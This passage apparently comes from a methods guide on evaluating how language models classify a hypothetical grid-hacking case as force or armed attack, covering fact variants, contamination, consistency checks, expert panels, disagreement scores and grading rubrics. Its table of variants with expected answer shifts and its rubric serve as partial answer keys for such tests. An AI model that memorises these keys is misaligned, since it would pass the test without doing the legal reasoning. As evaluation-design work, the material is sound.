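A fact belongs in the case if at least one serious reading of the rule makes it relevant. On the narrowest reading, the important facts are deaths, injuries and broken equipment. The Congressional Research Service describes a cyber weapon as force if its physical effects resemble those of firepower, but adds that the United States recognises some attacks without such effects as part of armed conflict. On broader readings, it matters how long the power was off, how many people lost it and which services failed. One national position in CCDCOE's collection includes damage to a state's "critical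 infrastructure and/or functioning". It also covers the consequences the attacker intended or could reasonably expect, so the grid case includes what State A intended and knew.

The extent of a state's involvement also matters. According to *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017), the *Tallinn Manual* treats it as force to give an organised group malware and the training to use it against another state, but not merely to fund a group of hackers. The grid case avoids this issue because State A's own intelligence service carries out the operation. For State C, the relevant facts are when the warning arrived, how precise it was, how much State C could do and how serious the harm was.

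Before running any model, the tester should write down which way the answer should move under each reading when a fact changes. These predictions partly serve as an answer key.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table lists a first set of variants. Each variant changes only the facts listed in its row, except the last two, which replace the whole attack.

| Version | What changes | Expected effect |
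|---|---|---|
| Short outage | 9 hours instead of 36 | Force and armed attack no more likely |
| Long outage | Nine days, with no further deaths | Force and armed attack no less likely |
| Settled deaths | Doctors agree that the power loss killed both patients | Force and armed attack no less likely |
| Burnt transformers | The code also destroys twenty transformers | Force and armed attack more likely, above all on readings that require physical damage |
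| Wiped computers | The code erases control computers, which take three weeks to rebuild | Depends on whether lost data counts as damage |
| Accident | State A meant only to copy files and did not expect an outage | Force and armed attack no more likely |
| Late warning | State B warns State C one hour before | Breach by State C less likely |
| Precise warning | The warning identifies the servers | Breach by State C more likely |
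| Opened dam | The code opens a dam, as State A intended, and the flood kills 900 people | Clear case: force and armed attack |
| Defaced website | The code replaces a ministry's home page for an afternoon | Clear case: neither |

Many rows use "no more likely" or "no less likely" because a threshold may lie outside the range the variants cover. A model that answers "no" on armed attack at 9 hours, 36 hours and nine days may have a high threshold, as Finland's position does, but one that answers "yes" at 9 hours and "no" at 36 is inconsistent on any reading.

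The first version of the grid case included the wiped computers, which left it unclear whether anything had suffered physical damage. A variant that includes them helps show which reading a model actually applies. Suppose a model's stated rule is that only physical damage counts, but its answer changes from "no" to "yes" when the code erases the computers. The model is either treating lost data as physical damage, which its explanation should state, or applying a broader rule than the stated one.

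Changing one fact at a time shows which change moved the answer and keeps the test small. Six facts with two possible values each can be combined in 64 ways, while a base case and six single changes need only seven versions. But this design can miss facts that matter only in combination. For example, some lawyers might ignore the length of an outage unless people died because of it, so neither a long outage nor established deaths from the outage would change their answer alone, but both together would. If facts would matter only in combination under some reading of the category, the tester should add a version that combines them.

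A change to one fact can also suggest others. A reader told that a whole country lost power for nine days will assume that many patients died, so the variant has to say that there were no other deaths. Saying so prevents that inference but makes the story harder to believe. A three-day outage would be more credible, but it might be too small a change to affect anyone's answer.

The panel does not have to answer every variant. There are eleven versions including the base case, so getting a hundred usable answers for each would take 1,100 answers per question, or 275 specialists if each read four versions. It is cheaper to have the same hundred members answer the base case and the clear cases, and to use the written predictions for the rest, though those predictions may be wrong. Any money for more panel answers should go to the variants on which the tester is least sure what lawyers would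 say, such as the accident.

### Clear cases on both sides

The opened dam and the defaced website help a tester interpret answers to the cases between them. If a model calls the grid case "contested", it may be judging soundly or using the label out of habit. If it also calls the dam contested, the label is probably a habit. A model that classifies the defaced website as an armed attack may be reacting to words such as "malicious code" and "State A".

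The dam was one of Harold Koh's examples of force, and 900 deaths should qualify even under readings that require physical harm. At the other extreme, the Congressional Research Service notes that Schmitt's proposed factors exclude operations that cause only minor inconvenience or irritation. A case can be clear for one threshold and not for another. In a thesis on cyber attacks and the use of force, Valo argues that a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic until it stops responding, is not an armed attack unless it causes deaths or severe damage. A long denial-of-service attack on a country's banks might therefore be a fairly clear "no" on armed attack but a poor anchor for the question about force, because some governments might count it as force. The panel has to confirm that nearly all experts agree before the tester treats any case as clear.

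The question about State C needs its own clear cases, because the dam and the website are of little use for it. In a clear breach, State B identifies the servers a month ahead, State C's police could disconnect them within minutes, and a minister forbids it. In a clear case of no breach, the code crosses State C's cables for a few seconds and nobody there has any reason to suspect it.

A model may call the dam an armed attack because its training data included Koh's speech, or one of the many articles that repeat the example. It may still be unable to apply the rule to new facts, so at least some clear cases should be unfamiliar, such as code that overrides the pressure controls in a chemical plant and kills the workers on the night shift.

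### Fixing what is known and unknown

If a question leaves the facts open, two models can disagree because their answers concern different events. In *Is the attack on Iran illegal*, an informal poll of models by the AI software company Opper, one model answered that the attack was illegal unless a clear exception applied. Another, Grok 4.1 Fast, voted "no" and defended Israel's strikes of 26 October 2024. These answers may concern different attacks, so they don't show that the models disagree about the law.

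The grid case follows the rule that a test should stipulate its facts, even though the cause of two deaths is disputed, because its facts include that doctors disagree and that no more evidence will emerge. If the cause were left out, one lawyer would assume that the outage was to blame and another would not, and the tester would mistake this for a disagreement about the threshold. Because the doubt is stated, every judge has to decide how the law treats two deaths that the attack may or may not have caused. Some will ignore the deaths as unproven and others will give them partial weight. Comparing the results with those from the variant in which the cause is settled shows how much of the disagreement comes from that choice.

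Models sometimes reject the facts they are given. In the experiment by Abboud and colleagues, which named real countries in conflict or tension, one Qwen model rejected the premise in only one of the two versions in 22.3% of pairs, for example by objecting that the events had not happened. The researchers set their scenarios in 2028 so that they could not coincide with events in the training data. When they changed the year to 2023, the figure rose to 27.8%. Telling models to assume that the stated facts were accurate reduced these one-sided rejections. The grid case is set in the future, includes an instruction to accept the facts, and names no real country.

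### Disguising real events

Real incidents provide plausible details for test cases, but they may also appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model can score well on a test with an answer key by reproducing memorized answers. Even when a threshold is contested and there is no correct answer to memorize, the model may repeat what commentators or governments said about the event instead of classifying the facts in the prompt.

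The first version of the grid case had this weakness. In December 2015, hackers whom the United States and Britain later linked to Russian military intelligence opened breakers at about thirty Ukrainian substations and wiped computers. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. The first version mentioned a military intelligence unit, thirty substations and wiped computers, so a model could easily recognise the attack, and its answers about State A might then be answers about Russia. The test version removes all three details.

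A disguise should not change legally relevant facts by accident. Moving the attack from January to March helps hide its origin, but it also makes the loss of heating a little less dangerous. This doesn't matter here because the grid case is not meant to reproduce the Ukrainian attack. A tester who wants to compare a model's answer with what experts have written about a real incident has to keep the original season.

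Li and colleagues replaced the names of countries, places and weapons in their historical scenarios, then checked whether models still recognized the events. They gave each model the beginning of a scenario and looked at whether its continuation closely matched the historical record. For open models, they added a statistical test based on the probabilities that a model assigns to each token of a text. One common test of this kind averages the logarithms of the lowest probabilities. An unfamiliar text usually contains some tokens with very low probabilities, so an unusually high average suggests that the text was in the training data. They could not run the statistical test on closed models, whose owners do not release the detailed probabilities it requires. They discarded every scenario that failed either check.

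Both checks look for remembered text, but a model can recognise an event from its outline without remembering a sentence about it. The refusals in the same study suggest that this happened. All three closed models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict even though the names had been removed, while no model refused any scenario from the post-Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. A tester can check for this kind of recognition by asking several models, in separate conversations, which real event a case most resembles. Most will name an event because the question asks for one, but if they all name the same event, the case needs further changes to make that event harder to recognise.

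Invented cases can also become contaminated once they are published, because developers may include them in the training data of later models. A tester should therefore publish only a few examples to show the method and keep the scored cases private, with spares to replace any that leak. The tester should also turn off web search in chatbots that have it, or the model may find a published discussion of the case that was not in its training data.

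## Scoring classifications when there is no single right answer

When a tester runs a model on all eleven versions of the grid case, many times per question, the answers are a mix of yeses, noes and hedges. Four methods can score these answers without an answer key for the contested cases. The tester can count correct answers on the clear cases, look for contradictory answers, measure how far the model's answers are from the expert panel's, or check whether a competent lawyer could defend each answer. The methods measure different things and can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so averaging their scores would hide most of the useful information.

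### Accuracy on clear cases

The simplest score is the share of clear cases that a model classifies as nearly all experts do. The opened dam, the defaced website and State C's two clear cases require six answers, and the correct answer is "yes" for three of them. A hedge counts as wrong because the facts in these cases don't justify one. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the answers right, but it would score higher on a set with more "yes" answers than "no" answers.

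Six answers are too few to show much. If a model gets all *n* clear cases right, a standard 95% lower limit for its true accuracy is *n*/(*n* + 3.84). Ten correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy of only 72%, and fifty raise the limit to 93%. Running the dam case fifty times gives little information about how the model will do on other cases. The same formula applies to the panel. If twenty experts all call the dam an armed attack, the share of all international lawyers who would agree could still be as low as 84%. A unanimous panel of a hundred raises the limit above 96%, which better supports the claim that nearly all experts agree.

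Clear cases are easy by design, so a crude rule can get them right. A model that set the threshold for an armed attack at a hundred deaths would classify both the dam and the website correctly, but its rule would be useless for a 36-hour outage with two disputed deaths. Because correct answers on clear cases show only that a model can distinguish a catastrophe from a minor incident, the score works better as an entry condition for harder tests. A model that misclassifies the dam is hardly worth testing further.

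### Answers that contradict each other

Some combinations of answers are wrong however the grid case should be classified. On the International Court's reading, every armed attack is also a use of force, so it is inconsistent to call the case an armed attack but not a use of force. The American reading also treats every use of force as an armed attack, so under that reading the two answers must match.

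| Answers about State A's operation | Court's reading | American reading |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force and armed attack | Consistent | Consistent |
| Use of force, no armed attack | Consistent | Contradictory |
| Armed attack, no use of force | Contradictory | Contradictory |
| Neither | Consistent | Consistent |

A model that finds an armed attack but no use of force is wrong under either reading. A finding of a use of force but no armed attack fits only the Court's reading, so the tester needs to know which reading the model used before scoring that answer.

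The constraint holds only because State A's own intelligence service carried out the operation. Article 2(4) binds only states, and some governments hold that a terrorist group can commit an armed attack on its own. If a private group had shut down the grid, "armed attack, but no state used force" could be a coherent answer, so the tester would have to drop the constraint.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a general method on this idea for tasks where nobody can check the answers directly. The tester looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, if a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong without revealing which. If a model classifies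 an incident as an armed attack but not as a use of force, it may be applying the first category too broadly or the second too narrowly.

In the grid test each question gets a fresh conversation, so no particular answer about force belongs with any particular answer about armed attack. The tester can compare shares instead. Let *f* be the share of runs in which the model finds force, and let *a*<sub>C</sub> and *a*<sub>US</sub> be the shares in which it finds an armed attack when told to follow the Court's and the American reading. A consistent model should satisfy, apart from chance variation,

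$$a_{C} \le a_{US} = f$$

If a model classifies an incident as a use of force in 50% of runs and as an armed attack, on the Court's reading, in 70%, then at least 20% of the paired answers are contradictory, however one pairs the runs. Contradictions can still occur when the armed-attack rate is no higher than the force rate. For example, if a model answers "yes" to each question half the time, independently, an analyst who asks both questions in separate chats has a one in four chance of being told that State B suffered an armed attack in which State A used no force.

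Whether a model's contradictions appear can depend on how the tester asks the questions. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 500 chatbot conversations against 57 rules based on OpenAI's published rules for its models. The models judged each rule in a separate call and also judged the whole set at once. A conversation that breaks any one rule also breaks the set, so the two methods should agree. They disagreed on roughly 40% to 80% of conversations with all 57 rules, depending on the model, and on 10% to 30% with a set of only two. In one conversation, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full set.

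The contradictions almost vanished when a model had to judge each rule and the whole set in a single response. The rules governed chatbot conduct, and no one seems to have made the same comparison for force and armed attack. The result still supports asking each question in a fresh conversation, because users who ask one question at a time won't get the consistency of a combined answer. Liao and colleagues also trained one model to match its verdicts on the whole set to its verdicts on single rules. They said the reverse would have been equally valid, so training for consistency can't settle which of two contradictory answers to keep.

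To score hedged answers, Liao and colleagues count "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. A similar scale works for the grid case if the value for armed attack may never exceed the value for force. A model that answers "yes" on armed attack and "unsure" on force then fails, while the reverse passes.

### Sensitivity checks

Contradictions can also arise between two versions of the same case. More deaths should never make an armed attack less likely. If a model finds an armed attack in 16 of 20 runs on the base case, but in only 6 of 20 once the doctors agree that the outage killed both patients, it has misjudged at least one version. Fluri and colleagues found failures of this kind when they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long since replaced, to make bail decisions. It was sometimes more willing to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

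A more capable model may fail less often, but even a very capable one can still fail this way. The same researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game. In 0.6% of them, its evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. A search targeting such failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A tester should likewise try many numbers of deaths and lengths of outage, and test more variants wherever the answers start to become inconsistent, since the few variants in the original table could easily miss the model's weak points.

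Some apparent violations are due to chance. When a model outputs "yes" in about half its runs, a drop of up to 30 percentage points between two versions is unremarkable with 20 runs of each. With 200 runs of each, that limit falls to about 10 points. A tester who makes dozens of comparisons should also expect a few false alarms and rerun suspicious pairs before reporting them.

A model that always answers "yes" passes every check that a change makes "yes" no less likely, so the set must also include changes that ought to reverse the answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for language models that score other models' answers, includes such reversals alongside tests of robustness, and creates them by inverting the meaning of a text. In the grid case, a tester can replace the defaced website with the opened dam.

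### Distance from the panel's answers

The tester needs the panel to compare a model's threshold with the one lawyers use. Suppose 20 experts consider the base case, each using the reading they think correct, and 12 find an armed attack, a share of 0.60. The tester puts the same question to three hypothetical models, 20 times each. The distance in the table is the gap between each model's share of "yes" answers and the panel's share.

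| Model | Score against the majority | Distance from the panel | Chance of agreeing with a random expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: "yes" in 20 of 20 runs | 100% | 0.40 | 60% |
| Y: "yes" in 11 of 20 runs | 55% | 0.05 | 51% |
| Z: "yes" in no runs | 0% | 0.60 | 40% |

Scoring against the majority treats a 12–8 split as if it were unanimous. Model X gets full marks even though eight specialists disagree with it, and Model Z, which gives the answer those eight would give, gets none. When scored by distance, Model Y is easily the best of the three. But Model X is still the better choice for someone who asks the question once and wants an answer most experts share.

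When the panel can give more than two answers, the tester can measure the distance between the model and the panel by adding up the gaps between their shares for each answer and halving the total. If the panel splits 50% "yes", 30% "no" and 20% "undecided" and the model splits 60%, 40% and 0%, the distance is half of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20, or 0.20. Halving keeps the distance between 0 and 1 and gives the same result as the simple gap when there are only two answers.

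An expert with a firm opinion would presumably give the same answer twenty times in a row. Each of the 12 who found an armed attack would then lie 0.40 from the panel, and each of the other eight 0.60, so none of them would score as well as Model Y, whose answers look like tosses of a slightly weighted coin. Random variation between runs also doesn't show that a model recognises that lawyers disagree. A small distance shows that many users asking the same question would together get about the same mix of answers as the profession would give, but not that the model judges the case well.

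The panel's own share is also uncertain. The simple margin of error used to plan a panel is unreliable for small groups and lopsided results. If all 20 experts agreed, for instance, it would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this. For an observed share *p* among *n* experts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

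If 12 of 20 experts answer "yes", the 95% confidence interval for the expert share is about 0.39 to 0.78. Model Y's 0.55 falls inside it, as would the share of a model that said "yes" in 8 or 15 of 20 runs, so a panel of this size can't rank those models by their distance from the expert share. The interval also extends below one half, so most international lawyers might answer "no", in which case Model X's perfect score would come from agreeing with the minority. A hundred experts with the same 60–40 split would narrow the interval to between 0.50 and 0.69. The model's share is uncertain too, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.74 for 11 "yes" runs out of 20, but adding runs costs far less than adding experts.

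An overall distance can also hide which lawyers a model resembles. If nine of ten lawyers from one alliance found an armed attack and only three of ten from elsewhere did, Model X would lie 0.10 from the first group and 0.70 from the second. Model Y, which looked close to the whole panel, would lie 0.35 from the first group and 0.25 from the second, so it doesn't closely resemble either group.

### Measuring how contested a case is

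Before deciding how much a distance of 0.40 matters, a tester needs to know how divided the experts are, and in what way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes DELTA, a measure for laws, rules and other texts that tell people what to do. People judge whether a policy permits a given case, and separately whether it prohibits that case. The two answers are not always opposites. For example, if a school rule says "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student uses AI to quiz herself, a reader may not be confident that the rule permits this or that it prohibits it.

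The two answers combine into one number per person. It is 1 for a clear "permits", 0 for a clear "prohibits", and ½ if the person says "no" to both questions. In the grid case, the tester could ask each expert whether the facts amount to an armed attack and whether they fall short of one. If *x̄* is the average of the experts' numbers, the disagreement score for the case is

$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$$

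The formula comes from treating each expert's number as the chance that he or she would answer "yes" and drawing two verdicts at random from the panel. The verdicts conflict with probability 2*x̄*(1 − *x̄*), which is 0.48 for a 12–8 split. This probability can be at most one half, so dividing by one half puts the score, *d*, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (the panel as a whole is evenly balanced). A 12–8 split scores 0.96. The researchers score a whole policy by averaging *d* over all the cases they put to the raters.

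The score can be split exactly into two parts. For *n* experts with individual numbers *x<sub>k</sub>*, whose variance is *s*²,

$$d = \frac{4}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

The sum measures how undecided each expert is. An expert who is certain adds nothing to it, and one who is evenly torn adds the most. The variance term measures disagreement between experts. The table compares three invented panels, each with an average of 0.6. Experts would have to be asked how sure they are to produce numbers such as 0.9 or 0.3, since the pair of yes-or-no questions yields only 0, ½ or 1.

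| Panel of 20 | Indecision | Disagreement between experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 certain it is an armed attack, 8 certain it is not | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Each 60% sure that it is | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Ten 90% sure, ten 30% sure | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

The same vote total among experts can call for different answers from a model. When the experts are firm and split 12 to 8, a helpful answer would explain the two positions and who holds them. When each expert is 60% sure, there are no opposing positions to explain, and a flat "yes" would express more confidence than any expert has. A tester who recorded only one yes or no per expert could easily confuse the two situations.

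DELTA measures how contested a case is, so it would be a poor way to score a model's answers. A model that answered "yes" in 8 of 20 runs would get 0.96, the same as the panel, even though its majority answer was the opposite. The score also changes fairly slowly near an even split. An even split scores 1.00, an 80–20 split 0.64 and a 95–5 split only 0.19, so DELTA is better at separating lopsided cases from contested ones than at ranking contested ones. Dong and colleagues stress that scores are comparable only within one set of cases and raters. They also tried replacing people with simulated raters, but the simulated and human scores for 20 campus speech policies correlated only moderately, at 0.48.

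Entropy is an older way to measure the same kind of spread. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to the verdicts of what they call reasonable interpreters. If a share *P*(*y*) of the interpreters gives answer *y*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

For yes-or-no answers, entropy also runs from 0 to 1, and a 12–8 split scores 0.97, almost the same as under DELTA. The gap is wider when only one of twenty experts dissents, which gives an entropy of 0.29 but a DELTA score of 0.19. If "undecided" counts as a separate answer and all twenty experts choose it, entropy is zero because they all gave the same answer, while DELTA gives the maximum score of 1. DELTA's treatment seems better for contested thresholds, since a case that leaves every specialist undecided is hardly clear. Entropy is more convenient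 when a question has several answers that don't fall on a scale from yes to no.

He and colleagues had a panel of five open models judge whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For five especially contested rules, the researchers then told all the models to follow the same interpretive strategy, such as reading a rule narrowly or in light of its purpose. Entropy was at or near its highest when the researchers named no strategy.

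The same comparison on a human panel would help separate the ambiguity of "armed attack" from the vagueness of "scale and effects". Perhaps 17 of the 20 experts would find an armed attack if told to use the American reading, and 7 if told to use the Court's. The disagreement score would then fall from 0.96 to 0.51 on the American reading but only to 0.91 on the Court's, so choosing the Court's meaning would settle very little of the disagreement.

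Lower entropy is not always an improvement. In a separate experiment, the same team had a model rewrite rules so that different interpretive strategies would give the same result. A duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty became a ban on promoting or condoning it, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but a response that never mentions torture satisfies the new version more easily than the old one. A tester could similarly define an armed attack as any operation that kills at least ten people. Nearly everyone would then agree on the grid case, but they would be applying a rule that no state has accepted.

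### Accepting more than one answer

If experts can defend more than one classification, the tester can accept them all and count only the rest as wrong. The permissible set could include every answer that at least a fixed share of the panel endorses, such as a quarter. With a 12–8 split, both "yes" and "no" would qualify, so Models X, Y and Z would all score 100%. This method is fair to a model that takes a minority position, but its scores don't distinguish the three models. It becomes more useful when a model's other answers narrow the set. If a model follows the American reading and has already found that State A used force, "yes" is the only permissible answer on armed attack.

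The method depends on how the experts are questioned. A panel member who thinks both answers are defensible must still pick one when asked "Was this an armed attack?", and the recorded answer then looks the same as a firm opinion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the choice of a model grader. Developers usually choose the grader that agrees best with human ratings. Across 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models, graders selected by their agreement with single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than graders selected using ratings that let people mark every label they considered reasonable.

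When more than one label is reasonable, how much raters appear to agree depends partly on how they break ties. If a person and a model would both accept either "toxic" or "harmless" for a comment, but the person habitually chooses "harmless" and the model habitually chooses "toxic", they will appear to disagree. Two other raters might appear to agree only because their tie-breaking habits match. An early version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that, when a task allows several valid labels, single choices are not enough to determine which labels each person would have accepted, even if no rater makes a mistake.

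The 12–8 panel illustrates the loss. In one version, all 20 experts accept only the answer they gave. In another, two accept only "yes", eight accept only "no", and ten find both defensible but choose "yes" when they have to pick. Both versions produce 12 yeses and 8 noes. But in the second, 18 experts accept "no" and only 12 accept "yes". Model Z, which never agrees with the majority, therefore gives the more widely accepted answer every time.

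For each set of facts, panel members should say which classification they think is correct and which ones a competent colleague could defend. The tester should also record "no" separately from "impossible to say". Guerdan and colleagues did a case study of toxic comments using data that merged "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option. They had to guess how many of the people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic", and which of five models looked best depended on the guess.

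Richer scores can mislead too. The early version contains a proof that two ways of scoring can rank the same systems in opposite orders unless improving on one always means improving on the other. Models X and Y illustrate this. In the toxicity study, under one assumption about the merged option, the model that scored best on two measures comparing whole distributions of ratings did about 90% worse at the filtering task than the model that scored best on simple majority agreement. The tester should choose a score based on what users will do with the answers. The permissible set matters more than the exact split to an adviser who needs to know whether a legal position is tenable, while the split matters more to a ministry that wants to predict how foreign lawyers will react.

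A permissible answer also needs defensible reasoning. To count an interpretation as reasonable, He and colleagues require that it rely on the text of the rule, have some legal or practical support, and contain no contradictions. Those conditions would exclude the answer of an expert or model that found an armed attack merely because State A seemed threatening. They won't settle every dispute about which answers are permissible, and the researchers admit that they chose their list of interpretive strategies ad hoc.

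*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge would ordinarily survey competing definitions, weigh policy considerations and justify choosing one plausible reading over the others. A model that answers only "yes" does none of this, yet it can still get a perfect permissible-set score. Unless the tester grades the reasons separately, it gets the same credit as a model that sets out both readings before choosing.

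### When the panel is wrong

Scoring a model by how closely it matches a panel rewards it for sharing the panel's errors. If three of the 12 experts who found an armed attack had overlooked the sentence saying that doctors disagree about the two deaths, and would otherwise have answered "no", the corrected split would be 9 to 11. A model that took that sentence into account and answered "yes" in 45% of runs would be 0.15 away from the panel's recorded share of "yes" answers, while a model that overlooked it, as the three experts did, might match that share exactly.

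Misreadings of this kind are the easiest errors to fix, because a second round in which the experts give reasons for their answers should expose them. The tester can also apply the logical constraints and sensitivity checks to the experts. An expert who finds an armed attack but no use of force, or who becomes less willing to find an armed attack as deaths increase, should have a chance to reconsider before any model is compared with the panel. The tester should not remove an expert merely for reaching an unusual conclusion, because that would inflate the agreement the panel is supposed to measure.

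Errors caused by hindsight or political preference are harder to detect, since the people who make them can usually give respectable reasons. Simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, in which human raters made errors 30% of the time, offer limited reassurance. These errors had less effect than tie-breaking habits on which grader came out best, because every grader faced the same flawed ratings, but they did distort estimates of how common a property was. By analogy, a flawed panel may still rank several models in roughly the right order even if the distance it gives for each is wrong. But the simulations assumed that the graders didn't make the raters' errors. Models that learned from the panel members' articles may well share the panel's errors, and the panel would then favour those models.

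What states generally accept as an armed attack partly determines what the term means in law. A model's disagreement with almost every government is therefore stronger evidence of error than its disagreement with a panel of academics.

Tests that don't use the panel's split become more valuable as confidence in the panel falls. Fluri and colleagues designed their consistency checks for models that might eventually surpass the humans evaluating them, when human opinion would be a poor guide to the truth. A tester can use the same checks on a model that disagrees with the panel. If the model contradicts itself, or its answer shifts in the wrong direction when deaths are added to the facts, the disagreement is probably the model's error. If it passes, the tester should investigate the disagreement and read the model's reasons before marking it down.

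## Grading the legal reasoning

Even a tester who cannot say whether the grid case was an armed attack can show that an argument about it is bad. Suppose a model gives this answer:

> State B suffered an armed attack. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court held that any use of force that endangers civilians is an armed attack, and this operation killed two hospital patients.

The answer reaches the same conclusion as 12 of the 20 experts on the invented panel. But the Court reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and doctors in the grid case disagree about whether the outage killed anyone. The answer also omits that the United States interprets the term differently. Any method that scores only the conclusion would give this argument full marks, even though lawyers on both sides of the dispute would reject it.

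### A rubric for the armed-attack question

A rubric lists in advance what earns marks. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading open legal answers, concludes that writing a rubric for the particular task improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else does. The rubric below is for the version of the armed-attack question that lets the model choose its reading. Fixed items have a right answer, while judgment items earn marks for the quality of the reason, whichever conclusion it supports.

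| Item | Kind | What earns the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Fixed | States the rule accurately for the reading it uses |
| Rival reading | Fixed | Says that the International Court and the United States read "armed attack" differently, and whether this affects the result |
| Authorities | Fixed | Every source exists and supports the point for which the answer cites it |
| Legal status | Fixed | Does not present the *Tallinn Manual* or one government's position as binding |
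| Facts | Fixed | Reports the facts correctly, including the doubt about the deaths |
| Coverage | Fixed | Considers how long and how widely the power failed, what harm followed, and the lack of physical damage |
| Logic | Fixed | Reaches a conclusion that follows from its own rule and reasons |
| Disputed deaths | Judgment | Gives a reason for counting, discounting or ignoring them |
| Gravity | Judgment | Gives a reason why a 36-hour outage without physical damage is or is not grave enough |

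One answer might give the two deaths no weight because nobody has proved what caused them. Another might give them some weight because State A knew that hospitals depended on the power and cut it anyway. Both deserve the mark, unlike an answer that mentions the deaths without explaining how much weight they carry.

Fixed items can contain hidden judgments. For example, lawyers dispute whether an armed attack requires a hostile intention, so the rubric should neither require a discussion of State A's intent nor penalise one. The rubric also shouldn't require all of Schmitt's factors, since they are predictions and concern force, not armed attack. The tester can find such mistakes by applying the rubric to the panel members' own written reasons. If careful experts on one side keep losing marks on a fixed item, the item is probably faulty.

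The tester should report the fixed and judgment marks separately, because a thoughtful discussion of the deaths can't make up for an invented court case.

### Checking the structure by formal methods

A computer program can check some of the fixed items without making legal judgments. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model translates a legal rule and its analysis into a formal language, and a small, separate program accepts or rejects the result. For a rule such as a filing deadline, the program can prove that the answer follows from the rule as written. For open-textured terms, it can check only that the analysis has the right structure.

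Their example is the power of the US Congress to regulate commerce between states. When Congress relies on an activity's substantial effect on that commerce, they list five factors, taken from *United States v. Lopez* (1995) and later cases:

1. whether the activity is economic
2. whether the statute ties the conduct to movement between states
3. whether Congress made findings about the effect on commerce
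4. whether the causal link is too weak
5. whether the subject traditionally belongs to the states

The model must mark each factor "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The program rejects the analysis if a factor is missing, if the factors come in the wrong order, or if the entries contradict one another. The program can't check whether the activity is economic.

A similar form for the grid case would have fields for the reading, the finding on force, the length and extent of the outage, the physical harm, the disputed deaths and the conclusion. The program could reject an answer that follows the American reading and finds force but no armed attack. But it would accept "the outage was not grave, because 36 hours is shorter than a week", since that fills the field and contradicts nothing. The program can therefore grade the coverage item and part of the logic item,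 but a human or a model would have to grade the judgment items.

Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that the formal version may encode the wrong rule, and their own example shows how easily this could happen. Their version treats an analysis as inconsistent if it marks the second factor "supports", because the case should already have been decided under another heading. The second factor can therefore never favour Congress within the five-factor test, which is odd for a factor on the list. Similarly, if a tester made physical damage a condition of armed attack, the program would reject every answer based on a broader reading.

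The proposal predicts that the uncertain area will shrink as courts decide more cases and later courts follow them. This is less likely for armed attacks. The International Court's judgments bind only the parties to each case, it has ruled on armed attacks only a few times, and it does not appear to have ruled on a cyber operation. The proposed system has also not yet been tested against ordinary legal AI.

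### How law benchmarks grade open answers

Most benchmarks that ask for written legal analysis use model graders, which are language models that score other models' answers. None of the benchmarks described here covers the armed-attack threshold, but they show what model graders can do.

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni et al., 2025) collects 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, some from courses on international law, with 2,841 open questions and a reference answer for each. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the grading instructions, which penalise errors such as invented statutory citations. GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 each grade every answer, and the lowest score counts. Of the 35 models from 2024 and 2025 tested on the open questions, GPT-5 scored highest, with 70.20 out of 100, and a small Llama 3.1 model scored lowest, with 10.00.

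To check the graders, three lawyers independently marked the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their marks differed by 1.95 points on average and had a correlation of 0.70. But correlation ignores differences in severity, so the team also reported a weighted kappa. If *D*<sub>o</sub> is the average squared gap between two graders' marks for the same answer, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average squared gap when every mark by one grader is paired with every mark by the other, then

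$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when two graders give identical marks and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. If one grader gives three answers 2, 4 and 6 points and another gives them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1 but the weighted kappa is only 0.37. The three lawyers' kappa averaged 0.49.

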